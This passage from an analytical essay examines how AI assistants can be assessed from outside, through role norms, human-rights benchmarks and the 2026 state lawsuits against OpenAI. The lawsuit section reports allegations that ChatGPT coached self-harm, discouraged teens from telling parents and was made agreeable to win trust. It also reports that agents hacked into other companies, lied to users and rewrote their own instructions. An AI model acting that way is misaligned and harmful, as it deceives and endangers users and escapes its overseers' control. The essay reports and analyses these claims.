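A student's request for an essay is harder to judge because the verdict depends on the system's role. A good tutor would refuse to write the essay and offer comments on a draft, while a good ghostwriter would write it. A good assistant might ask what the student hopes to get from the course. Companies have some power to choose the role, and they may prefer one with few duties. For example, a company that presents its chatbot as a friend invites people to confide in it without taking on a therapist's obligations.

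Much of the standard is also still undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society must decide what makes a good AI assistant, through agreement among everyone with a stake in it. They warn against simply adding up preferences. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair procedure might give them a veto. The people most exposed to a harm might also deserve more weight than the majority in deciding whether an output is harmful.

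Those are sensible rules for writing a new standard, but Ratti's definition of external assessment requires commitments that already exist. The norms for human assistants provide some of them, such as discretion, honesty and limits to loyalty. But those norms were not written for an assistant that serves millions of people at once, and they don't settle how much it should remember about each of them. An assessor can use the older norms where they clearly apply, as they do to the sister's secret, but she should not present her own idea of a good assistant as one that society has already agreed on.

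### Testing models against human rights

Researchers have also tried to measure how a model responds to questions about rights in general, regardless of what it is used for. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and put them to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. Half were yes-or-no questions that required a short justification. The rest used stories, dilemmas and built-in assumptions to bring out reasoning that might conflict with rights. Two of the researchers labelled all 4,496 answers by hand.

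| Label | ChatGPT 5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fanar 2 (Qatar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the Declaration | 73.1% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| Partially aligned | 15.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Misaligned | 11.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| Refusal, evasion or filtered answer | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

The misaligned answers rarely rejected a right openly. More often they appealed to efficiency, risk or science to justify a conclusion that the researchers considered incompatible with the Declaration. Asked whether a state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments, ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds that this respected the prisoner's autonomy. An assessor who looked only for insults or incitement would have missed that answer.

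Some of the labels are open to dispute. Answers from Grok and Gemini supported detaining someone who had made credible public death threats but had not committed violence. Raad and colleagues labelled this misaligned because they read Article 9 of the Declaration as prohibiting detention for anticipated conduct. But the article prohibits "arbitrary" detention, and a credible death threat is itself a crime in many countries. To judge whether the detention was proportionate, a court would need to know what the law said, how strong the evidence was and how long the detention would last. A short question cannot supply these facts, so the figures partly measure whether a model's answers match two annotators' judgments about incomplete cases.

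The same two people wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and they agreed on 82 per cent of the 270 answers they used to check each other's work. They also warn that the questions are much more confrontational than everyday requests, so Grok's figure of 42 per cent does not measure how often its ordinary answers conflict with human rights. The line between a bad opinion and a violation is also uncertain. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) used a language model to check chatbots' answers against human rights documents article by article. Its human annotators disagreed about whether answers that expressed reluctance to have drug addicts as neighbours were violations or personal preferences.

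A more basic question is whether a model has a stable tendency that can be measured. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had eleven models respond to government measures that each limited one of 24 rights. Each measure was either mild or severe, and the government took it in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. These combinations gave 144 scenarios, or 1,152 after translation into seven more languages. The researchers scored each response from 1 (strong rejection of the measure) to 5 (strong endorsement).

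The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones, and they accepted severe measures more readily when the scenario involved a natural disaster. But the scores also varied with the language and instructions used, which should not matter. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios. An instruction to defend government authority raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 2.27 to almost 5, while Claude Sonnet 4's reached only 2.4.

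The results also depended on whether the models answered with a number or in their own words. On a subset of 20 scenarios, none of the eleven models differed significantly from four human annotators when answering with a number. When answering in their own words, nine differed significantly, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the annotators did. An assessor who used only numerical answers would have missed these differences.

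These models are old and newer ones may be steadier, but the results show that an assessor should report how scores vary with language, format and instructions. A single score for "respect for rights" would leave out most of what she needs to know. A firm that gives a model new instructions should test it again. The large difference between Gemma and Claude suggests that resistance to such instructions is a property of a model worth measuring.

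Knowing the law is a separate ability from following it, since a model could know the law thoroughly and still leak a secret. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested whether models could identify a violation of the right to water, choose and rank the relevant legal rules, and propose remedies. Gemini 3 scored 57.7 per cent overall, GPT-5 53.7, Claude Opus 4.7 50.8 and a small open model, Qwen 3.5-9B, 33.9. This was a pilot with limited checks. Three scenarios received no expert ratings, and two people judging whether a sample of the proposed remedies were adequate agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Such a test could show whether a model is fit to help with an impact assessment.

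A model's general statements about rights may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Samway and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2025), who found only a weak correlation between the values that such tests detect and models' behaviour in situations where those values matter. In any case, endorsing an unlawful detention is not the same as detaining someone. The tests can help find models that need closer examination, but they do not show that a company has violated somebody's rights.

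Researchers could test agents more directly by creating hundreds of fictional email accounts, putting a secret in each, giving the agent ordinary errands and counting how often the secret reaches someone who should not have it. This would judge the agent against an old and specific commitment, keeping secrets, and a failure would be an action rather than an opinion. The agent might behave better if it inferred that the accounts were fictional, so the researchers would also need logs from real errands, with the users' consent.

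### Eight states sue OpenAI

American states have applied existing law to a general-purpose system without first deciding what it is for. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe.

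Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. The states also allege that OpenAI created rogue agents that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, and that the company could have foreseen the harm.

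Other allegations concern how OpenAI designed and presented ChatGPT. The states claim that the company made it agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. It also said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident in which an AI agent hacked into another AI company. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before the August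 changes, though the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

A claim of deception suits external assessment because testing it means comparing what a company said about its product with what the product did. A court does not need a list of ChatGPT's purposes to ask whether it was as safe as OpenAI led people to believe. The comparison can begin with advertisements and conversations, which exist outside the model. But the best evidence of whether OpenAI foresaw the harm is probably in its internal records, which a lawsuit can force it to hand over.

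But deception law alone would let a company sell a dangerous chatbot if it described the dangers honestly. Other suits focus more on the product itself. Florida, which sued in June, treats ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Evidence that a safer design was feasible often matters in such cases, and an engineer has to produce it, as when the bank had to look for a better model. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The second accusation, like the AI Act, addresses what a model could do.

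All these suits will probably have to address how safe a general-purpose system must be. Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a week and gives dangerous advice about self-harm in one of every million. It would be safe in almost every conversation but would still give such advice a thousand times a week. A court would need to know what users took "safe" to mean before deciding whether the word misled people. To decide whether the company should have done better, it would also need to know how many of the thousand cases a feasible safeguard would have prevented.
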